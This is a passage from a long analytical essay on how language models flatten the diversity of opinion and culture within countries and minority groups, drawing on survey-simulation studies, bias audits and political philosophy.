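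Ziaei had similar results with multiple-choice answers. Raising the survey-tuned Tulu's temperature from 0, where it always gives its most probable answer, to 1, where it picks answers at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, changed only 3.7% of its answers and raised the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For a survey-tuned version of Qwen, 7.1% of answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distance from people's answers stayed at 0.73.

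Raising the temperature within the allowed range restores little variety when a model strongly favours one answer. If one answer is r times as probable as another, then at temperature T it becomes r^(1/T) times as probable. Jang and colleagues found that on some tasks GPT-4o's most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. At a temperature of 2, the highest its interface allows, it would still be about 1,000 times as probable. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17. In a longer answer, the temperature applies to every word, so the sentences become incoherent before the opinions become varied.

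Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion survey question, repeating each one 50 times. For 57 of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. But it could correctly describe a 70–30 split even when it couldn't produce answers in that proportion, so identical answers don't prove that a model lacks information about how people differ.

### What one answer per persona can show

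Except in the temperature tests, Ziaei took each model's most probable answer for each persona, which removes spread even when the probabilities are accurate. Ziaei estimated how much spread would remain if a model instead gave each persona the average answer of the people who share it. The spread ratio would be about 0.31, both on average and for Nigeria. The survey-tuned model's ratio for Nigeria was only 0.11, which Ziaei takes as evidence that the model discards differences in answers that the personas can account for.

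That benchmark is too high for a model that gives its most probable answer. Suppose a country has two equally common personas. In the first, 90% of people answer 1 and 10% answer 5. In the second, 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 5. The average answers are 1.4 and 2.6, and a model that gave those averages would have a spread ratio of 0.35. But the most common answer is 1 for both personas, so a perfectly informed model at a temperature of 0 would answer 1 for everybody and have a ratio of 0.

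The temperature test is therefore better evidence that the tuned model's probabilities are wrong. Sampling from accurate probabilities would give a spread ratio near 1, but outside the WEIRD countries the tuned model's ratio reached only 0.34. Ziaei ran the test only on models tuned on the survey, so for the other versions of Tulu, taking the most probable answer could account for part of the low spread.

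Two of the six questions, on homosexuality and on men as political leaders, are a further limit because the data used to build the personas included answers to them. Leaving these two out lowers the tuned model's spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.43. All the prompts were also in English, although many of the real respondents had answered in other languages.

Survey tuning does not always reduce variety. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared models' predictions for 22 questions with the results of a later survey. The average variance was 0.10 for people's answers, 0.06 for a model without survey tuning, and 0.09 for two models tuned on earlier survey data. The models' variances correspond to spread ratios of roughly 0.77 without tuning and 0.95 with it. The tuned models' answer distributions still differed significantly from people's on at least 21 of the 22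 questions.

The tuning method may help explain why results differ. When Ziaei trained Qwen on people's answers as examples, Qwen's spread ratio fell by 0.05. It fell by 0.11 with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. It fell by 0.52 when Ziaei rewarded each answer according to how common it was among people in the country, because a model maximises this reward by always giving the most common answer. The first two results are too uncertain to rank confidently, but the order fits the mathematics of cross-entropy.

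### A check from cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have their own way of measuring agreement. Cultural consensus theory, which dates from 1986, estimates what a group collectively believes when there is no answer key. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate across a set of questions.
2. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible.
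3. Score each person by how closely their answers follow the pattern.
4. Average the group's answers, giving more weight to people with higher scores, to obtain the consensus answers.

The larger the share of variance the pattern explains, the stronger the consensus. Correlation ignores the overall level of people's answers, so someone who answers 1, 2, 3 counts as agreeing perfectly with someone who answers 2, 3, 4.

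In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied this method to World Values Survey answers on 12 subjects in ten countries. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany), and five have much more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Ten models answered the same questions for each country at a temperature of 0, using six differently worded prompts, giving 60 sets of answers per country. The researchers then compared the consensus among those 60 sets with the consensus among human respondents.

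In the table, "match" is the share of consensus answers that were the same for models and people after rounding. "Extra agreement" is the models' strength of consensus minus people's, in percentage points.

| Subject | Match, less diverse countries | Match, more diverse countries | Extra agreement, less diverse countries | Extra agreement, more diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88.0% | 80.0% | +12.1 | +22.8 |
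| Religious values | 80.0% | 100.0% | +17.6 | +16.7 |
| Science and technology | 48.0% | 36.0% | +15.0 | +20.2 |
| Ethical values | 49.5% | 33.7% | −21.6 | −10.1 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36.0% | 44.0% | −30.5 | −3.1 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on 8 of the 12 subjects in the less diverse countries and on 10 in the more diverse ones. On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but overstated how much people agreed. On science and technology, they agreed strongly on answers that often differed from people's.

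The models agreed less than people did on ethics and well-being. The published examples of well-being questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income or shelter, or has felt unsafe from crime at home. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands would presumably give similar answers, so the models' disagreement on well-being probably reflects poor information about living conditions rather than a richer picture of the population. The smallest models had particularly weak consensus on both topics, which supports this explanation.

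This variation comes entirely from differences between models and between prompts, not between simulated citizens. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, so similar training may produce some of the agreement. Most of the prompts also asked how "someone from" the country would answer, which invites a typical response. If all ten models correctly gave the typical Peruvian view of corruption, they would agree perfectly, and the method would count their agreement as exaggerated consensus.

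Ziaei's results contrast with Pothugunta and Lalor's on both religion and ethics. Pothugunta and Lalor found exaggerated agreement on religion, but Ziaei's survey-tuned Tulu kept 97% of the spread in people's confidence in religious institutions, perhaps because each persona described the person's religious identity. On ethics, Pothugunta and Lalor's ten models agreed less than people did, but Tulu gave the same answer about wife-beating for everyone. Models can therefore differ on a country's values even when one of them gives the same answer for everyone in that country.

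## Ways to restore variation and what they cost

A better prompt can restore variety only if the model already has information about a country's different groups and isn't using it.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give English-centred answers even when they write in another language. Stating the cultural context in the prompt made the answers fit the local culture much better. The gap between prompts with and without this context was over 10% in most of the models tested, which means the models already had much of the local knowledge.

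They also found steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make its answers more local. A single vector worked across languages and tasks, which suggests that models have a general mechanism for localising answers.

Veselovsky and colleagues found that answers vary less when they fit a culture better. Naming Bangladesh in a prompt may therefore correct a Western bias but also make answers about Bangladesh more alike.

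A model can also know things about a local culture that it fails to recall when asked in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares English with local languages on general questions and on questions about local culture. Suppose a model's accuracy on general questions is 80% in English and 65% in the local language, and its accuracy on cultural questions is 60% in English and 52% in the local language. Switching to the local language lowers accuracy by 15 points on general questions but by only 8 on cultural ones. The local language therefore seems to help the model recall cultural knowledge, which offsets 7 points of the general drop.

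Across 13 locales and roughly 80 models, this adjusted difference favoured the local language in nearly every setting. The adjustment assumes that a model's poor command of a language harms its answers to both kinds of question equally, which may not hold if one kind uses harder words.

### Inferring ethnicity from names

Another way to test what a model knows about a country's groups is to ask it to infer people's groups from their names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* did this in several countries. In India, some parliamentary seats are reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, and Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 129 of the 130 members who hold them. But members of parliament are public figures, so the model may have recognised them rather than inferred their group from their names alone.

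In Lebanon, where voter records include religious sect, the same model identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

For Uganda, the study compared the models' totals with the census. These are the percentages for the three largest groups.

| Group | Census | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek v3.2 | GLM-4.7 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
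|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baganda | 16.5 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 51.5 |
| Banyankole | 9.6 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| Basoga | 8.8 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

The models over-predicted the Baganda and the Banyankole, but GPT-4o and GLM-4.7-Flash slightly under-predicted the Basoga, although the paper reports that models over-predict all three groups. The samples contained only 500 to 1,000 names, so chance could explain GPT-4o's small excess of Baganda, but not a figure of 51.5%.

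The models had to pick one group per name, which can produce this pattern even if they have a good deal of information about Ugandan names. If 60% of the people with a certain name are Baganda and 40% are Basoga, the best guess for each of them is Baganda, so the total counts all of them as Baganda. Adding up the models' probabilities instead of their best guesses would avoid this, if the probabilities were accurate.

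Models sometimes leave out a small group entirely. Yezidis make up 1.2% of Armenia's population. Gemini put them at 1.0%, but GPT-4o didn't classify anyone in its sample as Yezidi. Whether a prompt can bring out knowledge of a small group therefore depends on the model as well as the group.

### Personas built from survey answers

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used personas that describe people by their values instead of their age, gender or education. Each persona came from a real respondent to the World Values Survey. A language model rewrote each of the respondent's answers to ten questions, on subjects such as religion and authority, as a sentence. To simulate Moldova, the researchers sampled Moldovan respondents, gave a model each persona in turn, and averaged the probabilities it assigned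 to each answer.

They tested 12 models on 35 other survey questions for ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national average better than prompts that gave a country or demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries that are poorly represented in training text, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value personas made little further difference.

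The simulated answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a calibration step. Raising the temperature spreads the probabilities out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. They corrected for this with an extra term:

new probability of option k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is that option's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. β takes the value that keeps the average answer unchanged. An invented example on a five-point scale, with T = 2, shows the effect.

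| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 81% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.02 | 0.47 |
| Higher temperature only | 18% | 55% | 18% | 6% | 2% | 2.18 | 0.86 |
| With the correction | 24% | 57% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 2.02 | 0.79 |

For each question, the researchers set T using people's answers to the other questions. This calibration brought the variety of the model's answers much closer to that of people's answers.

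Calibration keeps the average fixed, so it preserves any error in the average. It also can't restore variation when a model puts all its probability at one end of the scale. If a model gives a 100% probability that any Kenyan would answer 1 on a ten-point question about wife-beating, the average is 1, and it can stay at 1 only if everyone answers 1.

The main drawback is that the method requires surveying the population first, and national surveys include few people from small minorities. The method is most useful for estimating how people who have already taken one survey would answer new questions. Even this use needs more testing, because some of the 35 questions, such as how important religion is, cover subjects close to those in the personas.

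### Asking for a distribution, or mixing two models

Researchers can also ask a model for the range of opinion. Ziaei tried this with GPT-4o on 2,130 respondent-question pairs. In one prompt, Ziaei told the model to answer as a random person who fits the profile rather than as the most typical one. In another, Ziaei asked it for the probability of each answer, and a program then drew an answer from those probabilities.

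The table also includes a separate experiment in which Ziaei mixed two models. Each answer had a 95% chance of coming from the survey-tuned version of Tulu and a 5% chance of coming from Qwen 3.5 9B without survey tuning. The GPT-4o and Tulu rows come from different samples, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, usual prompt | 51.2% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
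| GPT-4o, as a random person | 45.2% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, stated probabilities | 39.5% | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Tulu alone | 58.3% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Tulu mixed with Qwen | 57.0% | 0.62 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost 12 points when it stated probabilities. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since scoring by accuracy favours the most common answer. But GPT-4o also overstated how much people disagree, with a spread ratio of 1.34. On wife-beating, the ratio rose from 0 to an almost perfect 1.02. On the importance of family, which nearly everyone rates highly, it rose from 0 to 2.02, so the model went from showing no disagreement to overstating it.

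Mixing reduced accuracy much less, but its benefits were uneven. Indonesia's spread ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.53, and Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36, which is still far too low. Ziaei calls Qwen the "unaligned" model, but the paper also lists it among the instruction-tuned models, so it had post-training but lacked the survey tuning.

A few stray answers can greatly raise the spread ratio. Nigerians' answers about wife-beating have a standard deviation of 1.99. A model that answered 1 for 95% of them and 10 for the other 5% would have a standard deviation of 9 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or 1.96. Its spread ratio would be 0.98, even though the dissenters were chosen at random.

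Ziaei's conclusion that mixing can't recover 64% of the spread among Nigerians holds only when Qwen supplies 5% of the answers. In a preliminary test over all twelve countries, a half-and-half mixture reached a spread ratio of 0.98, meaning the simulated people disagreed about as much as real ones. But their opinions became less like those of real people. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 45.9%, and the distance from people's answers grew from 0.60 to 0.70.

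### Names in place of group labels

A prompt can suggest a person's background through a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man". Wang and colleagues tried two names for each of four groups, Black and White men and women. Names improved the portrayals of Black personas, with exceptions such as Black men in Llama-2, and helped less for White men and women. Names also can't signal that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, and these were two of the groups that models portrayed worst.

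*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested names with titles, such as "Ms. Garcia", on five newer open models. Compared with labels, names reduced stereotyped wording, brought survey answers closer to people's and narrowed the differences in quality between groups. Presenting the person's traits as interview answers also helped. OLMo-2-7B did best, ahead of a Llama model ten times its size.

Some of the added variety may come from using several names. The researchers collected ten responses for each of ten names per group, while all 100 responses to a label prompt came from the same description. Ten different surnames could make the responses more varied even if a single name had no advantage over a label.

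Names work as signals only if the model links them to the right group. Gemini could infer little about a Lebanese person's sect from a typical Roman Catholic name. Names can also suggest a person's class or age, which the researcher may not have intended. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that a study's conclusions can depend on which cue it uses, so testing several is safer.

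### Which answers go together

A model can match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still misrepresent how those answers go together. In a country where half the population is religious and half accepts divorce, most religious people might reject divorce and most others accept it. A model that assigns the two answers independently would get both proportions right, but about half of its simulated religious people would accept divorce.

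| Simulated or real person | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, accepts divorce | 10% | 25% |
| Religious, rejects divorce | 40% | 25% |
| Not religious, accepts divorce | 40% | 25% |
| Not religious, rejects divorce | 10% | 25% |

The model reproduces the country's disagreement on each question, with a spread ratio of 1 and a distance of 0 from people's answers. But half of the religious people it simulates accept divorce, compared with a fifth of real religious people, so its answers don't reflect the social divisions behind that disagreement.

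In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such links, using World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. They compared persona prompts for Phi-3, a small model, with OpinionGPT. Other researchers had made OpinionGPT by training versions of Phi-3 on posts from Reddit communities, such as one where people ask Germans questions.

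OpinionGPT matched the answer shares better for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then checked, for each pair of questions, whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other. They scored how closely the pattern of correlations matched the survey's, with 1 as a perfect match, and repeated the comparison for broad topics.

| Source of answers | Match for pairs of questions | Match for pairs of topics |
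|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Survey averages shuffled at random | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompts did slightly better here, but both methods were much closer to random shuffling than to real people. The ranking depends on the measure, though, because OpinionGPT came slightly closer to the real size of the correlations between pairs of questions, with a typical error of 0.638 compared with 0.679 for persona prompts.

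This test concerns ten group averages, not individuals. The models answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered more than one, and the test couldn't detect the error in the divorce example. Williams and colleagues suggest having a model complete the whole survey in order, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

Calibration and model mixing both adjust one answer at a time, so neither restores the correlations between answers to different questions. Both methods may even weaken these correlations, because adding random variation separately to two answers makes them less correlated.

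### The problem of ever finer categories

One remedy for a label as broad as "Indian" is to specify region, religion and caste as well, but this leaves little data on each group. Five regions, six religions and four caste categories make 120 groups, so a survey of 1,000 people would have about eight respondents per group on average, and none for many groups. A model would then have to guess what most of the groups think, and each guess could become a new stereotype.

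Wang and colleagues object to identity labels in general, because a label implies that identity explains the answer. When GPT-4 replied to a friend's post about moving to a new planet, it opened with phrases such as "Hey girl!" when told to answer as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when told to answer as a White man. Race had no obvious bearing on the reply.

For users who only want varied ideas, researchers tested alternatives to demographic labels, including political leanings, star signs and short invented biographies. All four models could produce their widest range of responses without demographic labels, and the biographies usually worked best. These alternatives are useful for brainstorming, but they don't show how opinion differs between castes.

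When a prompt has to label a person, careful wording can limit stereotyping. Abels and colleagues found that personas predicted answers better when each sentence discouraged unwarranted inferences. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality shouldn't make the model assume that the person is conservative about everything. A prompt about a northern Hindu could likewise mention that many northern Hindus eat meat.

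Giving a model more information about each individual may help more than adding another demographic category. Ziaei cites work by Park and colleagues, who gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews. The simulated people matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But interviewing everyone for two hours removes most of the savings that make simulation attractive.

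A practical rule is to divide a population only where the answers differ. In Pew's figures, vegetarianism among Hindus varies much more by region than by caste, so region matters more for a question about diet. Caste would matter a great deal for a question about whom people marry. All five regions in the Indica benchmark agreed on whether tinted car windows are legal, so that question needs no division.

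### Three ways to answer a question about a country

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to give new parents in India. The chatbot could use the regional answers in Indica, which come from only five people per region, to reply in three ways.

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Give a range | Jewellery is common in North and Central India, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. |
| Name the group described | In North India, people often give jewellery. |
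| Ask which community is meant | Which part of India is the family from? |

A range takes longer to read, and users still have to work out which part applies to them. It also contains more claims that could be wrong. A model asked for variety can exaggerate it, as GPT-4o did in its stated probabilities about the importance of family. A chatbot that always gives a range may therefore describe divisions that hardly exist.

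It is quicker for the chatbot to name the group its answer describes. A user buying a gift for a family in Chennai can then see that an answer about North India doesn't apply, but has to ask again. If chatbots name North India every time, people interested in other regions will always have to ask again, and the North will remain the default, though a more visible one.

Asking a clarifying question first delays the answer and doesn't help someone who knows only that the couple is Indian, or a student who wants an overview of the country. Asking about region is fairly harmless, but asking about religion or caste prompts users to reveal something sensitive, often about another person.

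For the gift, a short range of answers with named regions seems best, since it takes one sentence and lets most users choose for themselves. Interpretive alignment, which Das and colleagues propose for religious questions, combines the same two elements. If the user has already mentioned Chennai, the chatbot can give just the southern answer and label it as southern.

Asking the user is worth the delay when a mistake would be serious and the user can easily find out the right answer. If someone is cooking for an Indian guest, the chatbot can ask whether the guest eats meat instead of inferring the guest's diet from region, religion and caste.

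## What flattening means for minority communities

A false picture of a whole group is harder to correct than a wrong guess about one person. Political philosophers have argued for decades about what exactly is wrong with misrepresenting a group, but they had schools, laws and neighbours in mind, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to chatbots.

### Misrecognition

*The Politics of Recognition* (1992), by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, sets out the thesis that people can suffer real damage when the society around them shows them a demeaning picture of themselves. Some feminists, for example, have argued that women who absorbed a picture of themselves as inferior may not take up new opportunities even when no formal obstacles remain. In Taylor's account, people work out who they are in dialogue, at first with parents and others close to them, and they continue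 these conversations in their heads for life. He thinks this dependence on others isn't new, but the risk of going unrecognized is. Social rank once fixed people's identities, and everyone took those identities for granted. People who have to discover their own identity also have to win recognition for it, which they can fail to do.

Taylor writes of both nonrecognition and misrecognition, and the caste audits include an example of each. Nonrecognition occurred when Gemini removed the word "Dalit" from an email, and misrecognition when it generated a picture of a person with a lower-caste name sweeping a dirty street.

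Taylor's examples of harm involve parents, partners and a whole surrounding society. A chatbot is none of these, so applying his argument to a drawing or an edited email takes an extra step. That step is easiest to defend for people who confide in chatbots. In a 2026 essay in The Jakarta Post, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin cites Harvard research on the growing use of AI for emotional support and companionship, and argues that people seldom question assumptions that reach them through an attentive conversation in their own language. The harm could also be indirect, because a chatbot's portrayal of Dalits could influence employers and neighbours, whose opinions Dalits then have to live with. Both routes are plausible, but counting outputs can't confirm either.

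Taylor also notes that Herder, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, applied the ideal of being true to oneself to peoples as well as individuals, and thought each had an original way of being human. Being true to one's people can conflict with being true to oneself. A model that gave every Indonesian user a distinctively Indonesian answer would respect the nation's originality but fail the Indonesians who live differently from most of their compatriots.

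### Treating a culture as if it had an essence

In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), the philosopher Uma Narayan warned feminists about a mistake that developers could easily repeat. Feminists of colour had objected that generalisations about "all women" took privileged women as the standard. Some writers responded by distinguishing between women of different cultures, but then generalised just as freely about the women within each one. Narayan argues that this damages feminist aims, and that contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures need particular care.

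Naming a country in a prompt can also flatten the diversity within that country, since answers that fit a culture better tend to vary less. When models gave a Muslim mourning custom for a family of Batak Christians in North Sumatra, they avoided a Western default but still chose a custom from the wrong religion.

In *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), the political theorist Anne Phillips describes a double standard in which people tend to explain what minorities and non-Westerners do by their culture, but treat Westerners as individuals who make their own choices. For example, some European governments tried to prevent forced marriages by banning marriages with overseas partners below the age of 18, 21 or 24. Phillips objects that such bans treat all parents in the affected groups as coercive and all young women as submissive.

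The survey-tuned Tulu model that Ziaei tested shows a numerical version of this double standard. The Britons it simulated disagreed with one another, while nearly all the Nigerians it simulated gave the same answer. Not every model showed this gap.

Phillips would still talk about groups, but she would treat culture like class or gender, as something that influences what people do without determining it. Opponents of racism can regard race as an unsound category and still support affirmative action, because rejecting the category doesn't remove the disadvantage. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *Rethinking Recognition*, likewise accepts that cultural injustice is real, but wants a politics of recognition that doesn't make group identities more rigid. By this standard, a chatbot that refused to generalise about Dalits at all would be no improvement, because it couldn't explain caste discrimination.

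In the Multiculturalism Bites interview *Anne Phillips on the Multiculturalism and Liberalism*, Phillips says that institutions that assume citizens are alike almost always end up with a gender bias, and often a class or regional one. Language models follow a similar pattern. When they aren't given a persona, their answers are closest to those of better-off Europeans, and when asked about India in general, they tend to describe northern and central customs.

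### Minorities within minorities

Minority communities have their own hierarchies. Research on "minorities within minorities" examines who is harmed when a state gives a community more control over its affairs. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, whom Phillips quotes, observed that policies meant to reduce inequality between groups can reinforce "power hierarchies within them". *Between intra group vulnerability and inter group vulnerability* lists women, children, LGBTQ+ people, members of lower castes and people on low incomes among those at risk. Bader (2009), in *Associative democracy and minorities within minorities*, describes a serious dilemma, because inequality between majorities and minorities may itself be a reason to give minorities more autonomy.

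Developers face a small version of this dilemma when they decide whom to trust about a community. Das and colleagues suggested that chatbots should refer some religious questions to a scholar or community elder. But one of the Bangladeshi Hindus they interviewed valued chatbots because caste rules kept him from touching certain scriptures. If the elder upholds those rules, the chatbot would be sending him back to the people who exclude him.

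Better training text has the same weakness. A large collection of writing by Bangladeshi Hindus would probably correct many of the Indian details in models' answers. But if educated upper-caste men wrote most of it, members of the lower-caste Matua sect might be no better off. Under the usual position in human rights law, a community's rights don't override those of its members. *Diversity within Minority Groups*, from the United Nations System Staff College (UNSSC), states that minority rights do not justify discrimination inside the minority. A developer could apply the same rule by asking a community's less powerful members for objections before treating its leaders' account as correct.

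### Four harms and the evidence for them

Worse advice harms the person who asks. Barkin's essay begins with a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. The chatbot recommended putting his own preferences first, speaking directly and perhaps cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. The friend noticed that this was an odd fit for Indonesian family life. Another user, a Bangladeshi Hindu woman, asked about a Bengali saint and got an answer about the god Rama. These users' own reports are evidence that people receive such answers. But both users recognised the problem, and their reports don't show how many people follow such advice or how it turns out.

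A group's absence from shared stories can affect members who never ask a model about their group. A Muslim child in Uttar Pradesh could read dozens of GPT-4 Turbo's stories about local families without finding a Muslim family. Taylor's argument gives a reason to expect that such children would come to feel less at home in their own state, but this is an inference, because Seth and colleagues counted the families in the stories and did not study readers. The effect would also depend on how much else the child reads.

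Outsiders' false beliefs about a group can harm it even if none of its members uses a chatbot. Wang and colleagues connect this harm to a long history of people speaking for others. Relatives and carers have often promoted medical treatment for autism, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma got less attention. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people, although the two groups get around differently. A company that tests a product on simulated blind users risks making the same mistake in a product that blind customers then have to use. Wang and colleagues showed that models' portrayals often resemble outsiders' imitations, but they based their case for harm on history and did not measure it. The Bangladeshi Hindus feared that sexualised images of goddesses would invite ridicule, but their fear is not evidence that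 the ridicule occurred.

People may also feel pressure to present themselves as the expected type. Phillips describes critics' worry that multicultural policy can force people into a "regime of authenticity", in which they have to match an official version of their culture to be heard. Wang and colleagues refer to "double consciousness", the experience of seeing oneself through the eyes of a dominant group. If models keep describing non-binary life as a struggle over pronouns, someone who happily uses both "he" and "they" may have to explain why they don't fit. This harm depends on more assumptions than the others, because the output has to change other people's expectations, and those expectations have to change how someone behaves. Researchers could test part of this by showing members of a group either uniform or varied descriptions of it, then asking them to introduce themselves to a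 stranger.

People don't absorb everything they see. Barkin cites the anthropologist Brian Larkin, who found that Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano interpreted Bollywood films as support for their own values of propriety. But Barkin argues that those viewers knew the films were foreign, while a chatbot that writes perfect Indonesian has no obvious sign of a foreign origin. This distinction is reasonable, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people are more critical of a chatbot when its origin is visible.

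### Neighbourhoods in order of merit

A picture that distinguishes between communities can also be demeaning. For *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham, of the universities of Oxford and Kentucky, sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. In each query, they asked which of two places came out ahead on one of 311 qualities, such as safety, bread and beauty. The places included countries, states, cities, and neighbourhoods in London (51), New York (73) and Rio de Janeiro (38).

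They told the model that it had to pick and should reply with one name only. They asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed, because the model sometimes favoured whichever place came first. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose it neither time. Its score stayed the same if the model chose it once. A London neighbourhood could score from −50 to 50 on each quality.

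When asked where people are more beautiful, the model favoured neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents in all three cities. The pattern held for questions about where people are uglier, more ignorant or smellier. Within Brazil, the model rated people in São Paulo and the Federal District as smarter than those in northern states such as Amazonas, where most people are mixed-race, Black or Indigenous.

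The model distinguished between parts of a city, as critics of national stereotypes ask, but it ranked them from best to worst along familiar social and racial lines. It also gave each neighbourhood a single rank, as if its residents were all equally beautiful or ignorant. Showing more variation within a place is therefore an improvement only if the differences are real and relevant to the question.

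The method exaggerates how strongly the model holds these preferences. Kerche and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the tenth power. If the model originally gave one neighbourhood a probability of 60% and the other 40%, it would pick the first about 98% of the time. The first would usually win in both orders and gain a full point, just as it would if the model had been certain. Ordinary users also see milder answers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT's public website for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria instead of naming one.

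Kerche and colleagues describe their discussion of race and wealth as interpretive. They did not correlate the rankings with census data, so the strength of the link is also unknown, as is whether race or income matters more. The University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, is firmer than the paper, describing the neighbourhood rankings as closely aligned with social and racial divides.

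Nguyen and Lin (2026) provide a more rigorous test in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, using a question whose answers can be partly checked. They asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They identified each neighbourhood by name, coordinates, or both, and compared the ratings with recorded violent crime.

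In Los Angeles, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents less safe, even after Nguyen and Lin controlled for crime and income. If two neighbourhoods had the same crime rate and household income, but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points lower, DeepSeek V4 1.35 points lower and Qwen2.5-14B 1.62 points lower. Other differences between the neighbourhoods, such as street lighting, could account for some of the gap. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the crime rate are so closely correlated (0.75) that the researchers couldn't separate their effects on the ratings.

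The bias is hard to remove. When given only coordinates, most of the models rated nearly every neighbourhood the same, so hiding the name removed useful information about crime along with the stereotype. When Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini each neighbourhood's true crime rank in the city, its ratings were still biased against areas of Los Angeles with a larger share of Hispanic residents.

### Too little text, or too much of it by outsiders

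A model may have learned little about a poorly documented country, and what it has learned may describe the majority rather than minorities. Kerche and colleagues found that Western Sahara came last for musicians, despite its tradition of desert guitar music, and suggest that the model treats a lack of text as a lack of music. A model can also misrepresent Hindus in Bangladesh by describing their country in terms of its Muslim majority and their religion in terms of its followers in India.

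Minorities in the United States face a different problem. Plenty of English text mentions Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, but outsiders write much of it, including police reports and news stories. Residents may also appear less often in flattering text. Nguyen and Lin cite a study which found that housing listings named neighbourhoods less often when more Black people lived there. Blind people are in a similar position if Wang and colleagues are right that models learn about them largely from sighted writers. The models' default answers matched the opinions of European Muslims worst, so living in a well-documented country doesn't guarantee a close match.

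A group's location is only a rough guide to which problem it has. Models ranked Brazilian neighbourhoods and states in much the same racial order as they would American ones, and India's tribes appear in stories mainly as nameless "tribal" people, as they might in an outsider's report. The amount of text about a group and how much of it members wrote matter more than location.

The two problems also need different remedies. More reliable text of any kind should help Western Sahara, but more text about Hispanic neighbourhoods could make the bias worse. Nguyen and Lin found that the better a model could tell a city's real neighbourhoods apart, the more closely its ratings followed the share of Hispanic or Black residents. Across the seven models, the correlation on one measure of knowledge was as strong as −0.94 in Los Angeles, but only −0.47 in Chicago. These figures don't control for crime,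 so some of the pattern may come from better-informed models tracking crime more accurately. The paper is also inconsistent, because Nguyen and Lin write in its limitations that recognising neighbourhoods does not linearly predict the bias.

Kerche and colleagues recommend that companies pay to digitise and license local archives and community media, with the communities keeping control. This would help with both problems, because it adds text that community members wrote. It works only where such archives exist and people agree to share them, and somebody still has to decide who speaks for the community.

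### Whose Indonesia?

Barkin objects to language models' tilt towards the West. According to the University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, the study behind the essay calls this tilt "epistemological flattening", meaning that one American outlook replaces many others around the world. The flattening of differences within Indonesia is a separate problem, and correcting the Western tilt could make it worse.

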